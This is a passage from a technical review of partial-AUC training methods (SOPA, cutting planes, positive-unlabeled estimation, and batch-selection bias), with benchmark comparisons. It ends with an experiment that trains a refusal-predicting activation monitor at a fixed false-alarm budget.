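Taking more batches of 50 doesn't help, because the error is a bias and not just noise. In *Ordered SGD*, Kawaguchi and Lu (2019) studied training on the cases with the largest losses in each batch. They proved that the gradient is unbiased for a different objective, in which a case's weight falls smoothly with its rank. When the method keeps one negative out of 50, a negative at the 1% mark has 61% of the weight of the very top one. At the 2% mark the figure is 37%, and at the 5% mark it is 8%. Kawaguchi and Lu wanted this smooth weighting, and it improved test error in their experiments, but the partial area would give full weight down to the 2% mark and none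 below it.

The bias also makes a model look better than it is. Classifier A from the earlier examples has a partial area of 0.35 for FPRs up to 2%, but estimates from batches of 50 negatives average 0.41 because the negatives kept from each batch are too easy.

How much harm this does depends on how quickly the loss changes near the top of the ranking. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied the average loss over the worst share of cases. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any one positive, the partial-area loss is exactly such an average, since the highest-scoring negatives give the largest losses. Levy and colleagues proved that batches underestimate this average, and that the gap is at most of order

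$$\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta B}}\right)$$

times the largest possible loss, where $B$ is the number of cases drawn, here the negatives in the batch. With $B=50$ and β = 0.02, $\beta B$ is 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The error can be nearly that large. Suppose 2% of negatives resemble positives and have a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0. The true average over the region is 1, but the average over batches of 50 is 0.64. If the loss instead changes gradually from one negative to the next, Levy and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to $1/B$ and no longer depends on β. When they trained linear models on digit images and ImageNet photographs, the error was negligible even with batches of ten. A monitor whose worst false alarms come from a small group of unusual users is closer to the 2% example.

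Researchers disagree about whether selecting within batches is sound, though their claims seem compatible. Kar and colleagues used mini-batches to train linear models on a partial area and say that their methods provably converge to the best solution. Zhu and colleagues call the approach a heuristic with no such guarantee and put its error at the order of $1/\sqrt{B}$ for batches of size $B$. Kar and colleagues' argument requires the loss on a sample to approach the loss on all the data as the sample grows, so larger batches would reduce the error, but more steps with batches of the same size would not. Their method was also fast. On KDD Cup data it reached a partial area of 64.8% within 30 milliseconds, while a method that used all the data at every step took over 1.2 seconds to do about as well.

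Small batches add noise as well as bias. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* points out that keeping a fixed share of each batch changes the cut-off score each time. Adam, Mácha and Šmídl (2020), in *DeepTopPush*, trained image classifiers in batches of 32 and found that their threshold, the highest negative score in each batch, jumped around from step to step. Carrying over one high-scoring negative from the previous batch steadied it, an early example of the methods in the next section.

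### Is the selection NP-hard?

Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract and introduction that selecting the cases inside the region is NP-hard, with no proof or reference in either place. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays practical as the problem grows.

The claim is wrong if taken literally. After the model has scored the cases, the selection only requires a sort, and a laptop can sort a million scores in under a second. The two-way partial area needs two sorts, one for each class.

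At each round of their training method, Narasimhan and Agarwal look for the set of $k$ negatives, and the ordering of positives against them, that the current weights handle worst. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten negatives from 1,000, but the worst set is always the ten with the highest scores. The method can then settle each pair separately, marking it as an error unless the positive scores more than 1 above the negative. The search takes little longer than a sort. For a narrow region it is faster than the same search for the full area, though training usually needs more rounds.

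Finding the weights that give a linear scorer the largest full area is NP-hard. Many papers had said so, but Zhou and Skiena (2023), in *Does it pay to optimize AUC?*, found no proof in the literature and supplied one. They start from the problem of finding the hemisphere that contains the most points from a given set on a sphere, which Johnson and Preparata proved hard in 1978. They treat every point as a positive and put one negative at the centre of the sphere. A linear scorer gives the centre a score of 0 and gives positive scores to exactly the points in one hemisphere. Its full area is then the share of points in that hemisphere, so a method that always found the best scorer would also solve the hemisphere problem.

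This proof also applies to the partial area, although Zhou and Skiena don't discuss that case. Their construction has only one negative, and a region that starts at an FPR of 0 always includes the highest-scoring negative, so the full and partial areas are equal in these examples for any β.

The hardness result assumes that the number of features, $d$, can grow. For a fixed $d$, Zhou and Skiena's method finds the largest full area in time proportional to $(mn)^{d-1}\log(mn)$. This is practical for two or three features, but with ten features, 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, $(mn)^{d-1}$ is about $5\times10^{47}$.

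Jiang and colleagues may have meant the joint problem of choosing the weights and the cases together, which is hard. But the full area is just as hard to maximise exactly, so NP-hardness can't explain why the partial area is more difficult to train. Surrogate losses avoid this problem in both cases. The remaining difficulty for the partial area is that the selection of cases changes and has to be tracked with small batches.

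### Other objectives with the same problem

Many other training goals depend on selecting cases by rank. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016) gives the example of a fraud detector that should catch as much fraud as possible while flagging only a limited share of honest customers. Adam and colleagues show that several such goals have the same form, counting errors on one side of a threshold that is itself the score of one of the cases. The table includes four of their goals and adds recall at a fixed precision, the partial area and the average loss over the worst cases.

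| Objective | What counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Precision or recall among the top $k$ | missed positives | the $k$-th highest score of all cases |
| Precision at a fixed recall | false alarms | the score of the last positive needed to reach that recall |
| Recall at a fixed precision | missed positives | the lowest score at which precision is still high enough |
| TPR at an FPR of β | missed positives | the score of the last negative in the top share β |
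| Top push | missed positives | the highest negative score |
| Partial area up to β | missed positives, averaged over $k$ thresholds | each of the top $k$ negative scores in turn |
| Average loss over the worst cases | losses above the threshold | the smallest loss in the worst share |

Top push is the partial area with β = 1/n, so the region contains one negative. Yang's family of objectives also includes measures of search quality and the contrastive losses used to train models to distinguish images, all of which compare each case with many others.

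In every row, the threshold depends on the scores of cases outside the batch, and it moves when the weights change. Adam and colleagues tried treating it as a fixed number during each step, and training failed. The gradient has to include how changing the weights affects the score of the case that sets the threshold.

Small-batch bias also affects high-recall goals. Adam and colleagues required at least five positives in each batch of 32. When a batch has five positives, a 95% recall target puts the threshold at the lowest-scoring one. On average, only five sixths of all positives score above that point, so the model is trained for a recall of about 83%.

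The two-way partial area has both problems. With β = 0.02 and a recall floor of 0.8, a batch of 50 negatives and five positives has only one negative and one positive in the region, so only one of the batch's 250 pairs contributes to the gradient.

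## How do training methods choose the examples that count?

A training method can avoid the bias of selecting within a batch by scoring every negative before each step, or by carrying ranking information from one batch to the next, as DeepTopPush did. Most later methods learn a threshold instead, adjusting it until the right share of negatives scores above it.

### Searching the whole dataset

Narasimhan and Agarwal's support vector method scores all the training data in every round. It trains a linear scorer with weights $w$ by minimising

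$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\xi .$$

The first term keeps the weights small, $\xi$ is the hinge loss over the region, and $C$ sets how much the loss counts. For FPRs from 0 to β, that loss is the largest loss over any set of $k$ negatives. So $\xi$ has to satisfy one requirement for every set of $k$ negatives and every list of pairs that could count as errors:

$$\xi\ \ge\ \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{\text{listed pairs}}\Big(1-\big(s(x_i^+)-s(x_j^-)\big)\Big).$$

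For a fixed set and list, the right-hand side is linear in $w$, so each requirement is a flat plane that touches the loss from below. There are far too many to write down, but only a few matter near the minimum. The cutting-plane method finds those few:

1. Start with no requirements.
2. Find the $w$ and $\xi$ that minimise the objective under the requirements collected so far.
3. Score all the data with this $w$, take the $k$ highest negatives, and list every pair in which the positive leads by less than 1. This gives the requirement that the current solution violates most.
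4. Stop if $\xi$ falls short of it by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

In the small example with one feature, the positive has the value 0, the negatives have 1 and −1, β is 0.5, and we set $C=1$. At $w=0$ the negatives tie, so suppose the method picks the one at 1. This gives the requirement $\xi\ge 1+w$, and the new minimum is $w=-1$ with $\xi=0$. At $w=-1$ the other negative has the higher score, and the true loss is 2. The method adds the requirement $\xi\ge 1-w$, and the minimum moves to $w=0$ with $\xi=1$. The true loss there is also 1, so the method stops after two requirements.

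The method needs at most on the order of $C/\epsilon+\log(1/C)$ rounds to bring the objective within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value. This guarantee is much stronger than any that the methods for neural networks can give. However, each round has to score and sort the full dataset. Narasimhan and Agarwal tested only linear scorers, though they note that kernels would extend the method to nonlinear ones. With a neural network, step 2 would no longer be a simple quadratic problem. The method therefore suits linear models on datasets small enough to score repeatedly.

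If the region starts at an FPR of α above 0, the loss is no longer convex. Narasimhan and Agarwal propose two ways to handle this, one of which is a convex substitute. With the substitute, the search in step 3 only has to find how many of the top negatives to place above each positive. A positive still needs a lead of 1 over each negative inside the region. It needs no lead over the negatives that the region skips, but it is penalized for scoring below them, even though they don't count toward the partial area.

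That penalty can keep training from finding a useful model. In the same example with FPRs from 0.5 to 1, the hinge loss falls to 0 at $w=1$ and $w=-1$, but the convex substitute equals 1 everywhere between them. Because the substitute is flat there, the $\lVert w\rVert^2$ term determines the result and gives $w=0$, which scores every case the same.

The alternative keeps the true hinge loss and writes it as a difference of two convex sums, one over all the negatives up to β and one over the negatives to be skipped. This is difference-of-convex programming, and each round has two steps:

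1. Replace the subtracted sum with its tangent at the current weights.
2. Minimise the resulting convex objective with the cutting-plane method.

A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function itself gives an upper bound on the loss, and the objective can't get worse from one round to the next. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.2 in the example. The first sum is 2 for any $w$ between −1 and 1, and the subtracted sum is $1+|w|$, whose tangent at 0.2 is $1+w$. The bound is therefore $1-w$, and with $C=1$ the next round gives $w=1$, where the hinge loss is 0. Starting at −0.2 leads to $w=-1$ instead. The procedure guarantees only a local minimum or a saddle point, and it has to solve an entire support vector problem in every round. Narasimhan and Agarwal found that neither version was clearly better on their test data.

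### A learned threshold for each positive

Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that works with small batches and neural networks. In finance, an average over the worst share of losses, such as the partial-area loss for one positive, is known as the conditional value at risk, and there is a known way to compute it without sorting. If one positive has the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ against the $n$ negatives, and $k=\beta n$, then

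$$\text{average of the } k \text{ largest losses}=\min_\tau\left[\tau+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^n\max(0,\ell_j-\tau)\right].$$

Suppose there are ten negatives, β is 0.2, and the losses are 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and four zeros. The two largest average 1.75. The expression in brackets takes these values:

| Threshold τ | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.90 |

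Any threshold between the third-largest and second-largest loss gives the right answer, and every other threshold gives a larger value. Training can therefore minimize the expression over the threshold and the model's weights together. For a fixed threshold, the expression is a sum with one term per pair, so a random batch gives the correct gradient on average.

The algorithm, which Zhu and colleagues call SOPA, stores a threshold $\tau_i$ for every positive in the training set. Each step goes as follows:

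1. Draw a batch of positives and a batch of $B$ negatives, and compute the loss of every pair.
2. For each positive in the batch, count the negatives whose loss is above its threshold. Call this number $c_i$.
3. Move the threshold by a small step size $\eta$ times the gap between the count and its target:

$$\tau_i\leftarrow\tau_i-\eta\left(1-\frac{c_i}{\beta B}\right).$$

4. Update the model's weights with the gradients of the pairs above their thresholds, each scaled up by $1/\beta$. Ignore the other pairs.

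With 50 negatives in the batch and β = 0.02, the target count is one. The threshold falls by $\eta$ if no negative is above it, stays the same if one is, and rises by $\eta$ if two are. Over many batches, it settles where 2% of all negatives are above it.

When its threshold is correct, SOPA gets no gradient for a positive from the 36% of batches that contain no negative from the true region. It uses one negative in 37% of batches and two or more in 26%. The method replaces the bias from selecting negatives within each batch with noise, which more training steps can average out.

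SOPA's stored thresholds can be out of date by the time it uses them. With 10,000 positives and 32 in each batch, it updates each threshold only about once every 300 steps, and the model changes in between. The thresholds also start at 0, so at first every pair with a nonzero loss counts, and the early steps resemble training on the full area.

Zhu and colleagues proved that SOPA needs on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon^4)$ steps to come close to a point where the loss is nearly flat, with a remaining slope of $\epsilon$. This does not guarantee that the point is a good solution, and no method covered here has a stronger guarantee for neural networks. Because the bound is proportional to $1/\beta$, narrowing the region from $\beta = 0.1$ to $0.01$ multiplies it by ten.

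### Exponential weights

Pairs enter and leave SOPA's sum abruptly, which slows the proof down and may slow training too. Zhu and colleagues therefore also give a smooth version, SOPA-s. It replaces the worst-case average with

$$\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\ell_j/\lambda}\right).$$

The gradient of this expression gives every negative a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_j/\lambda}$, so harder negatives count more but none drops out entirely. The constant λ decides how sharply the weight concentrates. For four negatives with losses of 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0, the shares of the weight are:

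| | Loss 2.0 | Loss 1.5 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection of the top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| λ = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| λ = 1 | 51% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| λ = 10 | 28% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

A λ near 0 trains against the single hardest negative, and a very large λ trains on the full area.

Because the average is now inside a logarithm, the gradient divides by it, and dividing by a noisy batch estimate gives a biased result. SOPA-s therefore keeps a running average $u_i$ of the exponentials for each positive. At every step it mixes the batch's average into $u_i$, then gives each pair the weight $e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}/u_i$. The proof requires each batch to change $u_i$ only slightly. In the main experiments, however, Zhu and colleagues fixed the new batch's share at 90%, so $u_i$ kept very little from earlier batches. They report that tuning this share improved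 the results further.

The bigger difficulty is choosing λ. No formula converts a β into a λ, and the right λ depends on the size of the losses. Halving every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling λ, so as the model improves and its losses shrink, a fixed λ spreads the weight over more negatives. Zhu and colleagues tested the approximation on one set of molecules with randomly generated models, and found that for a given β, some λ came close to the exact loss. This suggests the formula is flexible, but it doesn't help a user pick λ before training.

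In return, SOPA-s has a better guarantee. It also needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, but its loss is smooth, so the bound applies to the gradient of the loss itself rather than to that of a smoothed approximation. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but more positives in the training set increase it because there are more running averages to update.

### Ranges that start above zero, with batches

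Yao and colleagues start from the same difference of two sums as Narasimhan and Agarwal, but use small batches and allow neural networks. Both sums have corners where negatives swap places, so the method smooths each one with a Moreau envelope. For a function $f$ and a smoothing constant μ, this means looking for a nearby point that lowers $f$ without going far from the current weights:

$$v=\arg\min_{v'}\left[f(v')+\frac{1}{2\mu}\lVert v'-w\rVert^2\right].$$

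The slope of the smoothed function at $w$ is $(w-v)/\mu$, so finding $v$ is enough to get a gradient. Let $v_\beta$ be this point for the sum over all negatives up to β, and $v_\alpha$ the point for the sum over the skipped ones. The update, with step size $\gamma$, is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\,(v_\beta-v_\alpha).$$

The weights move towards values that do better against all the negatives up to β, and away from values that do better only against the skipped negatives. In the one-feature example with FPRs from 0.5 to 1, take $w=0.5$ and $\mu=0.25$. The larger sum is flat there, so $v_\beta=0.5$. The skipped sum falls as $w$ moves towards 0, so $v_\alpha=0.25$. The update raises $w$ by $\gamma$, towards the minimum at 1.

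Finding $v_\beta$ and finding $v_\alpha$ each take an inner loop of batches. These loops use learned thresholds much as SOPA does, but with two per positive, one for each end of the range. The loops have to get longer as training goes on, because the difference between two approximate solutions is less accurate than either one. In the neural-network experiments, each loop ran for 50 batches at the first outer step, 200 at the second and 5,000 at the tenth. Ten outer steps therefore take 38,500 batches, and twenty take 287,000. The total number of batches grows with the cube of the number of outer steps, and the proof needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ outer steps, which gives the method's $1/\epsilon^6$ bound.

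Yao and colleagues say their proof assumes a smooth model, which rules out networks with the common ReLU activation because that function has a corner at 0. The image networks they trained use ReLU, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their own experiments.

### Two-way areas and weighting functions

Requiring recall of at least $r$ adds a second selection, because only the lowest-scoring share $1-r$ of positives counts. Zhu and colleagues therefore apply the worst-case average twice. They first compute each positive's loss against the hard negatives, then average over the positives with the largest losses.

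With exponential weights, selecting among the positives as well takes one more running average, and the bound stays at order $1/\epsilon^4$. The exact version is harder because it compares each positive's loss with a second threshold. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of that loss, so the comparison brings the bias back. Zhu and colleagues remove the bias by adding variables that training maximises over while it minimises over the model's weights, and the bound for this version is of order $1/\epsilon^6$.

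In 2021, Zhiyong Yang and colleagues published a simpler approach for two-way partial AUC that uses no thresholds. They multiply each pair's loss by two weights, one that rises with the negative example's score and one that falls as the positive example's score rises. The result is a plain sum over pairs, so ordinary training works without stored information.

These weights are a problem because they depend on scores rather than ranks. Suppose the weight of a negative is the square root of its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hard negative with a score of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and an easy one with a score of 0.01 gets 0.1. If 2% of negatives are hard and 98% are easy, the easy ones still have 84% of the total weight. Their smaller losses reduce their influence, but the objective still doesn't specify a 2% region. Zhu and colleagues object that the approximation error may be large, which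 seems right for a narrow region.

### Losses for single cases

SOPA, Yao and colleagues' method and the weighting functions all compute a loss for every positive–negative pair in the batch. Jiang and colleagues remove the pairs. Their starting point is a property of the squared loss $(1-g)^2$, where $g$ is the positive's lead over the negative. Let $a$ be the mean score of the positives and $b$ the mean score of the negatives in the region. The mean loss over all pairs is

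$$\text{Var}(\text{positive scores})+\text{Var}(\text{negative scores})+(1-a+b)^2 .$$

For example, take two positives with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and two negatives with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The four pairs have losses of 0.49, 0.09, 1.21 and 0.49, which average 0.57. The mean score is 0.7 for the positives and 0.4 for the negatives, and both variances are 0.04, so the formula also gives 0.04 + 0.04 + (1 − (0.7 − 0.4))² = 0.57. Training has to compare each case only with two stored averages.

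Two steps remain before a batch can estimate this without bias. The last term is the square of an average, and squaring a noisy estimate makes it too large. Jiang and colleagues write the difference in means as $d=b-a$ and use

$$(1+d)^2=1+2d+\max_h\,(2hd-h^2).$$

For a fixed $h$, the right-hand side is again an average over individual cases. Training then becomes a minimax problem that minimizes the objective over the model's weights and maximizes it over $h$.

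The other step is to select the negatives. Each negative now has a loss of its own, which depends on its score $q$:

$$(q-b)^2+2(1+h)q .$$

A negative's loss rises with its score as long as $h$ is at least $b-1$, so the negatives with the largest losses also have the highest scores. The threshold formula from SOPA therefore applies, but all the positives share one threshold, which every batch updates. SOPA's separate thresholds for each positive were redundant in that the hardest negatives are the same for every positive.

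The function $\max(0,x)$ in the threshold formula still has a corner, which prevents a standard minimax solver from working. Jiang and colleagues offer two remedies. The first replaces the function with a smooth curve, $\log(1+e^{\kappa x})/\kappa$, which is too high by $0.69/\kappa$ at the corner and almost exact far from it. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$.

A large κ, however, requires the solver to add a penalty of $\omega h^2$, because the paper's condition is that κ is at most $2+2\omega$. For κ = 10, ω must be at least 4, and a penalty of that size would by itself reduce the $d^2$ in the formula above to $d^2/5$. The objective still favors separating the classes, but it is no longer the squared loss. The penalty therefore introduces a new error while the larger κ removes another, and the claim of a vanishing gap holds only without the penalty.

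The exact version uses the identity $\max(0,x)=\max_{0\le c\le1}cx$. Each negative gets a stored weight $c$, which training pushes to 1 if the negative is above the threshold and to 0 if it is below. This brings back the lag, because a negative's weight changes only when the negative appears in a batch. Jiang and colleagues recommend the smooth version when time or memory is short and the exact version when bias matters more.

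Both versions need on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ steps to reach an error of $\epsilon$. (The abstract gives $1/\epsilon^{1/3}$, but the theorem bounds the error after $T$ steps by the order of $1/T^{1/3}$, which implies $1/\epsilon^3$.) The proof for the exact version also adds a small penalty on the weights $c$, so a negative just above the threshold gets a weight below 1. Halving that penalty can multiply the bound by about 23. The solver also computes two gradients per batch, one at the new weights and one at the old, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

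The work per step now grows with the number of cases in the batch rather than the number of pairs. With 32 positives and 32 negatives, that is 64 terms instead of 1,024. For a neural network the saving is probably negligible, because scoring a single image takes millions of operations. It would matter more for a small, fast scorer trained on batches of 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, which make ten million pairs.

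### Bias, cost and speed

The table compares the methods. $B_+$ is the number of positives in a batch, and $B$ is the number of negatives. Bias means a systematic difference from the surrogate loss over the chosen region. Every surrogate loss also differs from the partial area.

| Method | Region | Bias | Work per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and Agarwal, cutting planes | FPR from 0 to β | none | score and sort all data | $1/\epsilon$, to the lowest loss |
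| Narasimhan and Agarwal, difference of convex | FPR from α to β | none | a full cutting-plane run | no rate given |
| SOPA | FPR from 0 to β | none | $B_+B$ pairs | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| SOPA, exact two-way version | two-way | none | $B_+B$ pairs | $1/\epsilon^6$ |
| SOPA-s and its two-way version | FPR from 0 to β, or two-way | depends on λ | $B_+B$ pairs | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Yao and colleagues | FPR from α to β | none | $B_+B$ pairs | $1/\epsilon^6$ |
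| Zhiyong Yang and colleagues | two-way | yes, from the weights | $B_+B$ pairs | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Jiang and colleagues, smooth | FPR from 0 to β, or two-way | order $1/\kappa$, plus the penalty | $B_++B$ cases | $1/\epsilon^3$ |
| Jiang and colleagues, exact | FPR from 0 to β, or two-way | none before the penalty | $B_++B$ cases | $1/\epsilon^3$ |

Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound for Jiang and colleagues' methods by only 8. But $\epsilon$ doesn't measure quite the same thing in each proof, so these worst-case bounds are weak evidence about which method trains a real network fastest. For a region that starts at 0, the errors of SOPA and the exact version of Jiang and colleagues' method come from noise and lag, not from the objective, which is a reason to prefer those two methods to the weighting functions. For a region that starts above 0, Yao and colleagues' method is the only one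 in the table that uses small batches.

### Training without labelled negatives

All these methods require labelled negatives. In network security, for example, public blocklists supply malicious examples, but harmless traffic is often private and takes an expert to confirm. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains on labelled positives and unlabelled cases. It requires knowing π, the share of the unlabelled cases that are positive.

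Treating the whole unlabelled pool as negative would train the classifier to rank labelled positives above hidden ones. If 10% of the pool is positive and the classifier is good, the top 10% of the pool consists mostly of hidden positives, and training with β = 0.1 would use these as the negatives.

Kumagai and colleagues subtract the hidden positives instead. The pool is a mixture of positives and negatives in known proportions, and the labelled positives show how positives score. The FPR at a threshold is therefore

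$$\text{FPR}=\frac{(\text{share of the pool above the threshold})-\pi\,\text{TPR}}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled pool is positive (π = 0.1), and 8% of the pool and 60% of the labelled positives score above some threshold. The FPR is then (0.08 − 0.06) / 0.9 = 2.2%, and calculating it requires no labelled negatives. The same subtraction works for the partial area. Start with the share of pairs in which a labelled positive outscores a pool case in the region, then subtract π times the share of pairs of labelled positives in which the lower-scoring one is in the region.

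Each training step draws a batch from both sets and estimates the FPR at every score in the batch. The lowest score with an estimated FPR of at most β becomes the threshold for the region. The step then replaces each pair comparison with a smooth S-shaped curve and follows the gradient, treating the threshold as fixed. Fixing the threshold made training fail for Adam and colleagues, whose loss compared positives with the threshold itself. Here the threshold only determines which cases are in the region, and the gradient still includes the scores of those cases.

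The estimate is noisy when the region is narrow. In the example, with 50 labelled positives and a pool of 5,000, the estimated FPR of 2.2% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. In a batch with 128 cases of each kind, it would be about 2.7 points. Kumagai and colleagues call it natural to estimate the threshold from the batch, since the threshold is part of the objective. But this is again selection within the batch, with the same bias, and they give no convergence rate in their main analysis. They do show that the estimated area approaches the true one as both sets grow, with an error bound proportional to $1/((\beta-\alpha)(1-\pi))$. Their main experiments use β = 0.1 and 0.2, and a region of 1% would be much harder.

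The method also depends on π. With $\tilde\pi$ for the value the developer uses, the estimated FPR is wrong by

$$\frac{\pi-\tilde\pi}{1-\tilde\pi}\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

Using π = 0.08 instead of 0.1 in the example would raise the estimated FPR from 2.2% to 3.5%. The error is larger for a better classifier, because its TPR and FPR are further apart. When Kumagai and colleagues estimated π from the data, they got 0.38 for one image dataset where the true value was 0.2, yet the partial area on test data hardly changed. This may be because overestimating π makes the FPR look too low, so training uses a wider region than intended. That does little harm at β = 0.2 but could do more at β = 0.01.

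### Fixing one rate and maximising the other

A developer who already knows the operating point can train for the highest TPR at an FPR of β and ignore the rest of the region. One common approach penalizes false alarms, raising the penalty when the FPR is above β and lowering it when the FPR is below. Jiang and colleagues mention another, which treats the threshold as a function of the model's weights. The implicit function theorem then gives how much the threshold must change with the weights to keep the FPR at β.

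When training uses a smooth approximation of the FPR, the threshold changes by a weighted average of the changes in the negatives' scores, with the most weight on negatives close to the threshold. Training then raises the scores of the positives relative to these borderline negatives. Negatives far above the threshold have almost no influence because they will be false alarms regardless.

Partial-area training gives the largest losses to the negatives with the highest scores. Suppose ten of 1,000 training negatives are really positives with the wrong label, and they all score near the top. With β = 0.01, these ten make up the whole region, so partial-area training pushes the scores of real positives down. Training at a fixed FPR of 1% instead counts them as the allowed false alarms and concentrates on placing the other positives above the eleventh negative. But if the ten cases are real negatives,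 the fixed-FPR loss doesn't penalize their high scores, which is a problem when the system may have to run at an FPR below 1%.

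## What does training on a partial area gain and cost?

Real models have limited flexibility and limited data, so they rank some cases wrongly, and the training objective influences which ones. Training on a partial area can help by pushing these mistakes out of the region of use. If a model could learn exactly how much likelier each case is among positives than among negatives, training on the full area, on a partial area or with cross-entropy (the ordinary classification loss) would lead to the same curve, because ranking by that ratio gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR (Neyman and Pearson's result). How much a partial area helps depends on the model and the data, so only experiments can measure it.

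### Gains on benchmarks

Narasimhan and Agarwal ran the test closest to real practice. They trained linear scorers on two thirds of the KDD Cup 2008 breast X-ray data, tested them on the rest and averaged over five random splits. The region was the competition's own range, FPRs from 1.35% to 2.02%. Support vector training on that range gave a partial area of 0.638, and the same kind of training on the full area gave 0.612. (These figures count malignant spots, so they aren't comparable with the winning entry's 93% of patients.)

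The gain of 0.026 amounts to about five more malignant spots out of the roughly 208 in each test set. The results include no spreads, so it is hard to say whether five spots exceed the noise. Three other methods that target the same range did worse. The difference-of-convex version, which approximates the partial area more closely, scored 0.616, barely above full-area training. A boosting method scored 0.603 and a greedy one 0.562, both below full-area training.

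Narasimhan and Agarwal also predicted which pairs of yeast proteins interact, using 2,865 known interacting pairs and 237,384 random pairs that they assumed don't interact. For FPRs up to 5% and up to 10%, partial-area training almost always beat full-area training, and the gain was larger when they trained on less of the data. Although a narrow region uses fewer negatives, they would still outnumber the positives with a tenth of the training data, which would leave about 790 negatives in the 5% region and about 190 positives. On three of five public datasets, one of their two partial-area methods scored best for FPRs from 2% to 5%.

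In 2022, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to classify images using cross-entropy, then reset its last layer and retrained the whole network with each method. The table gives average TPRs for FPRs up to 30%, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs, and Melanoma contains skin images.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Best full-area method | SOPA | SOPA-s |
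|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.765 (0.014) | 0.782 (0.014) | 0.809 (0.025) | 0.778 (0.008) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.845 (0.002) | 0.868 (0.002) | 0.877 (0.003) | 0.869 (0.004) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.734 (0.005) | 0.747 (0.005) | 0.755 (0.004) | 0.747 (0.006) |

SOPA's lead over the best full-area method on CIFAR-10 is small but probably real, since it is more than twice the larger of the two methods' spreads. Its lead on Melanoma, 0.027, is three times as large but much less certain, because it is about the size of SOPA's spread and corresponds to only one or two of the roughly 58 melanomas in the test set. SOPA's lead over cross-entropy on Melanoma, 0.044, is more convincing. SOPA-s, the smooth version with the stronger guarantee, did no better than full-area training on any of the three datasets.

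Zhu and colleagues report dramatic improvements on Melanoma and on ogbg-molmuv, a set of molecules. On the molecules, the two-way area for TPRs above 60% and FPRs below 40% was 0.327 with their method, 0.260 with the best full-area method and 0.161 with cross-entropy. However, the test set has about six positives, and the TPR floor means only the two lowest-scoring ones count. The spreads for the first two methods are 0.164 and 0.130, so this result is almost no evidence about which is better.

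Jiang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. Their largest dataset, iNaturalist, has 20,460 photographs of fungi as positives and 151,560 of insects as negatives. For FPRs up to 30%, the exact version of their method scored 0.959 (spread 0.005), against 0.928 (0.003) for full-area training and 0.920 (0.003) for cross-entropy. These gains are far larger than the reported spreads. The other partial-area methods beat full-area training by only 0.003 to 0.009. The best of them, at 0.937, was a simple shortcut that selects negatives within each batch. Its result is not very surprising, because each batch contains about 900 negatives and a 30% region keeps 270 of them, which leaves the shortcut with very little bias.

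In these tables, all ten methods on iNaturalist score 0.0153 or 0.0154 higher for FPRs up to 50% than for FPRs up to 30%. The two-way area for TPRs above 30% and FPRs below 30% is exactly 0.1129 lower than the one-way area for all nine methods that have both. Jiang and colleagues say they tuned each method separately for the one-way and two-way measures. Separately trained models would normally differ by varying amounts, especially with spreads of 0.002 to 0.006. Until someone explains these nearly constant differences or repeats the experiments, the tables are weak evidence for the size of any gain.

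Kumagai and colleagues provide the best check against noise. They trained on 30, 50 or 100 labelled positives plus 5,000 unlabelled cases, ran each setting ten times, and tested on 2,500 positives and 2,500 negatives. They used eight datasets, with positives making up either 10% or 20% of the unlabelled cases, which gives 16 comparisons for each region.

With β = 0.1, their method achieved a higher partial area than full-area training in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and by 0.026 on average. With β = 0.2, it was higher in all 16, by 0.022 on average. The printed spreads are mostly between 0.02 and 0.1, but they mix runs with different numbers of positives and so overstate the noise in a paired comparison. In paired tests at the 5% level, full-area training was significantly worse than the best method, which was always one that trains on a partial area, in 13 of 16 comparisons at β = 0.1 and 14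 of 16 at β = 0.2.

### Gao's experiment with a real alarm threshold

All these results measure areas, but a monitor runs at one threshold. Gao tried partial-area training on LASR, the test of predicting refusals, with a new objective that covered FPRs up to 10%. Gao then certified a threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, as before.

| Training of the activation monitor | Full area | FPR at the 10% budget | TPR at the 10% budget |
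|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Partial area, β = 0.1 | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

The test set has about 490 requests of each kind, so the new monitor caught 16 more refusals and raised 10 fewer false alarms. It also beat the combined monitor, which caught 78.2% at an FPR of 9.1%. A developer who chose between the two activation monitors by full area would have picked the worse one for this budget. Linear interpolation between the ordinary monitor's two measured operating points suggests it would catch roughly 76% of refusals at an FPR of 6.7%, so the gain at an equal FPR is about five points.

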